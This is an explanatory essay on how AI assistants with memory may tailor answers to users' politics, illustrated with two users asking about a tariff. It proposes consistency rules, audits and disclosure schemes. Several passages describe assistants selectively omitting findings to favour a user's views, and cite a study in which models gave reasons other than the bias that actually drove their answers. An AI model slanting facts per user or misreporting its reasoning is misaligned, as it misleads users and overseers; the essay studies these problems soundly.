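The last answer contains no false figures, and a fact-checker might approve it. But it weakens "probably caused most of it" to "hard to say", and Ann can't tell from it that prices rose much less next door. If Ben gets the passing answer, he and Ann will disagree about the tariff's effect without knowing why.

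In the opening example, an assistant breaks the rule if it tells Ann that prices did not change and tells Ben that they rose by 5%. It may mention the new jobs first to Ann, because the rule allows a different order. But some people stop reading after the first sentence, so they may miss core claims that come later. A stricter rule could require the core claims to appear in the opening paragraph.

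To follow the rule, an assistant could first write an answer without any information about the user, then rewrite it for that person and check that the core is unchanged. Proma and colleagues built a similar system, in which the verdict on whether a statement was true stayed fixed and the chatbot chose the sources and style. The extra steps require more computing, and two users could still get different first drafts by chance. A company could reduce that problem by storing one draft for each common question.

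### How an auditor would check it

The auditor would compare claims instead of overall wording:

1. Send the question through many real accounts, at least twice in each.
2. Split every answer into separate claims, such as "prices rose by 5%" and "the tariff probably caused most of the rise".
3. For each core claim, record whether the answer states it, contradicts it or leaves it out.
4. Convert words such as "probably" to a common scale. The United Nations' climate panel, for instance, uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%.
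5. Compare the results for Democrats and Republicans, and use the repeated answers from each account to see how much variation comes from chance.

This would catch contradictions that ConsistencyAI's similarity scores could miss. The auditor should also repeat the test later in a conversation. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that models drift significantly from an assigned persona within about eight turns, so an assistant might follow the rule in its first reply but break it later.

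Even an assistant that ignores who is asking will sometimes include different core items in two answers. Suppose it includes each of the three core items independently 95% of the time. Two answers then agree on a given item, by both including it or both leaving it out, with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. They agree on all three with probability 0.905³, or about 74%. A regulator who punished every mismatch would therefore penalize about a quarter of pairs for chance variation.

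An auditor therefore needs to know how often answers include the whole core and whether that rate differs between political groups. If an assistant left the neighbouring country's price rise out of every answer, the rate would be the same for all groups, but every answer would be incomplete.

An audit needs many users to detect a small gap. If the contrary evidence appears in 90% of answers to one party and 78% of answers to the other, 80 users on each side would barely be enough to rule out chance. A gap of 3 percentage points would require about 1,100 on each side. An auditor who checks 20 claims should also expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold.

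The software that matches claims can be wrong too. If it misses 10% of claims in everyone's answers, a comparison between groups is still fairly reliable. The comparison is less reliable if one group gets simpler language and the software fails to recognize a claim in it, so people would have to check a sample of answers from each group.

### Showing the range of reasonable views

An assistant could show everyone the same range of answers instead of the same single answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole spectrum of reasonable responses to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable. An assistant can present this spectrum of responses without knowing anything about the user.

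*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025) suggests that ordinary models fall well short of representing the full range of views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked about 1,200 Americans how well answers from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions. On average, the models covered between 35% and 41% of the distinct viewpoints. Whether people feel represented is a good standard for opinions but not for facts, because someone who denies that prices rose may feel poorly represented by an accurate answer.

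Ghosh and colleagues propose a more visible version, in which a product shows several characters with different perspectives side by side. This might encourage people to compare arguments instead of accepting one polished reply, though Ann could read only the character who agrees with her. They note that researchers mostly evaluate such pluralistic systems with automated scores or expert ratings, so we know little about how ordinary users respond.

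The main weakness of Overton pluralism is that someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but acceptance and evidence can conflict. If 45% of voters deny a recorded price rise, their view is widely accepted but has no evidence behind it. Overton pluralism is therefore better suited to asking whether the tariff was worth it, or to a genuine dispute among economists, than to asking what a bicycle costs.

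### Telling users what memory changed

An assistant could keep its tailored answer and tell the user about the tailoring. Infobae describes an example from OpenAI's October revision in which someone wants to compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. For the tariff, the assistant could say, "I focused on jobs because you told me you work in a factory. Would you like the rest?"

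But OpenAI doesn't want a notice every time. thezvi summarizes the new guidance as telling the model to use what it knows silently or naturally when possible. That is sensible for dinner suggestions, where constant notices would be tiresome, but the model must still judge when a silent adjustment matters.

There is little evidence on whether such notices would help. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, flattering advice had much the same effect whether people thought it came from an AI or a person, so a label alone may not make people more careful. But that label described who wrote the advice, not how they had selected its content. Even with a notice that the assistant had picked favourable findings, Ann wouldn't know what the missing ones were.

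The assistant may also be unable to identify what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then favoured "(A)" on new questions but gave other reasons for their choices. Those models are old, but an assistant could still unintentionally report the wrong cause. A more reliable notice would show the user how the claims differ between an answer generated with memory and one generated without it. Generating both would roughly double the computation, and some of the differences would be due to chance.

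### Turning memory off for some questions

A company could avoid the problem by having a program classify each question and withhold the user's history when the topic is politics or health. The Princeton audit in effect tested this rule for politics. Memory had only a slight effect there, so switching it off would remove little slant from ChatGPT today. The rule could do more for products or accounts where memory has a larger effect.

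Health is a harder case because memory can protect the user. In another of OpenAI's examples, described by thezvi, someone who mentioned a severe peanut allergy in an old order asks the model to order chicken pad thai. In the good response, the model, which has access to that order, mentions the allergy and asks whether to add a note for the restaurant. If OpenAI had switched memory off for anything medical, the model might order a dangerous meal without a warning. Likewise, an assistant answering Ben's question about pneumonia should remember his mother's age and allergies but ignore his old doubts when deciding how prominently to mention the vaccine.

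Questions are also difficult to classify. "Should I buy a bicycle now or wait until spring?" is a shopping question, but a good answer depends on what the tariff did to prices. And Ben can still reveal his politics in the question itself.

### Letting some parts of an answer vary

Gârbacea's bounded personalization is a broader scheme that fixes accuracy and safety for everyone but lets style vary. She lists emphasis with style and tone as something that may vary, but omits it from her table of clearly appropriate changes, so its status is unclear. Her main protection against one-sidedness is a minimum standard of diversity, which the system must meet while satisfying the user's preferences as far as possible.

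The six findings on employment, which could leave Ann and Ben 78 points apart, show how much that minimum matters. Suppose the system must include at least one finding that goes against the user. Ann then sees two favourable findings and one unfavourable, which gives odds of 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1, or 67%. Ben sees the reverse and ends up at 33%. The gap shrinks to 33 points but doesn't close.

Gârbacea also wants users to be able to see, correct and delete the preferences a system has learned about them, and she calls for independent audits. She doesn't test whether her proposal keeps people's beliefs closer together. The consistency rule would give her scheme a more exact boundary, because it specifies which facts must reach everyone, not just how much variety each person should get.

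### Choosing the core claims

The hardest objection to answer about the consistency rule is that someone has to choose which facts go on the list, and that choice emphasizes some facts over others. The core claims about bicycle prices don't mention the 2,000 new jobs. A supporter of the tariff could say that an answer about prices alone makes the policy look worse than it is. An opponent could reply that nobody asked about jobs, and that mentioning them would be making excuses for the government. Whether or not the company includes the jobs, every user will get the same slant.

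Part of the objection applies to any answer, because no assistant can include everything. But if the company publishes its fixed list and records each change, the tariff's supporters can point to what is missing, which they can't do when facts are selected separately in millions of private conversations.

A relevance test can settle some disputes. Under its rule against lying, OpenAI tells its models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A company could apply the same idea to the list by including any finding that would noticeably change a reasonable reader's estimate. In the employment example, each of the six findings doubles or halves the odds. Leaving one out would move a reader from 50% to either 67% or 33%, so all six belong in the core. A finding that multiplies the odds by only 1.05 would move the reader from 50% to 51%, so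 the assistant could leave it out.

But economists may disagree about how strong each finding is, and the test works only for a specific claim. The new jobs are irrelevant to whether prices rose, but they matter if Ann asks whether the tariff was a good idea, and how much they matter depends on her values. The rule also doesn't address one-sided questions, because it covers only people who ask the same thing.

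A company could attach one list of facts to the whole topic and let each political side add well-supported facts it considers important, but not remove any. Ann would then hear about prices and Ben about jobs, whichever question they asked. This avoids the problem with Community Notes, where one side can block an accurate note by rejecting it. Someone would still have to decide what counts as well supported. OpenAI writes that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but its public survey was only advisory.

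The list would also grow. If ten groups each added two facts about the tariff, every answer would have to include 20, and few people would read to the end. People would read all of a list of three facts, but the assistant would have more freedom to choose what else to tell Ann and Ben.
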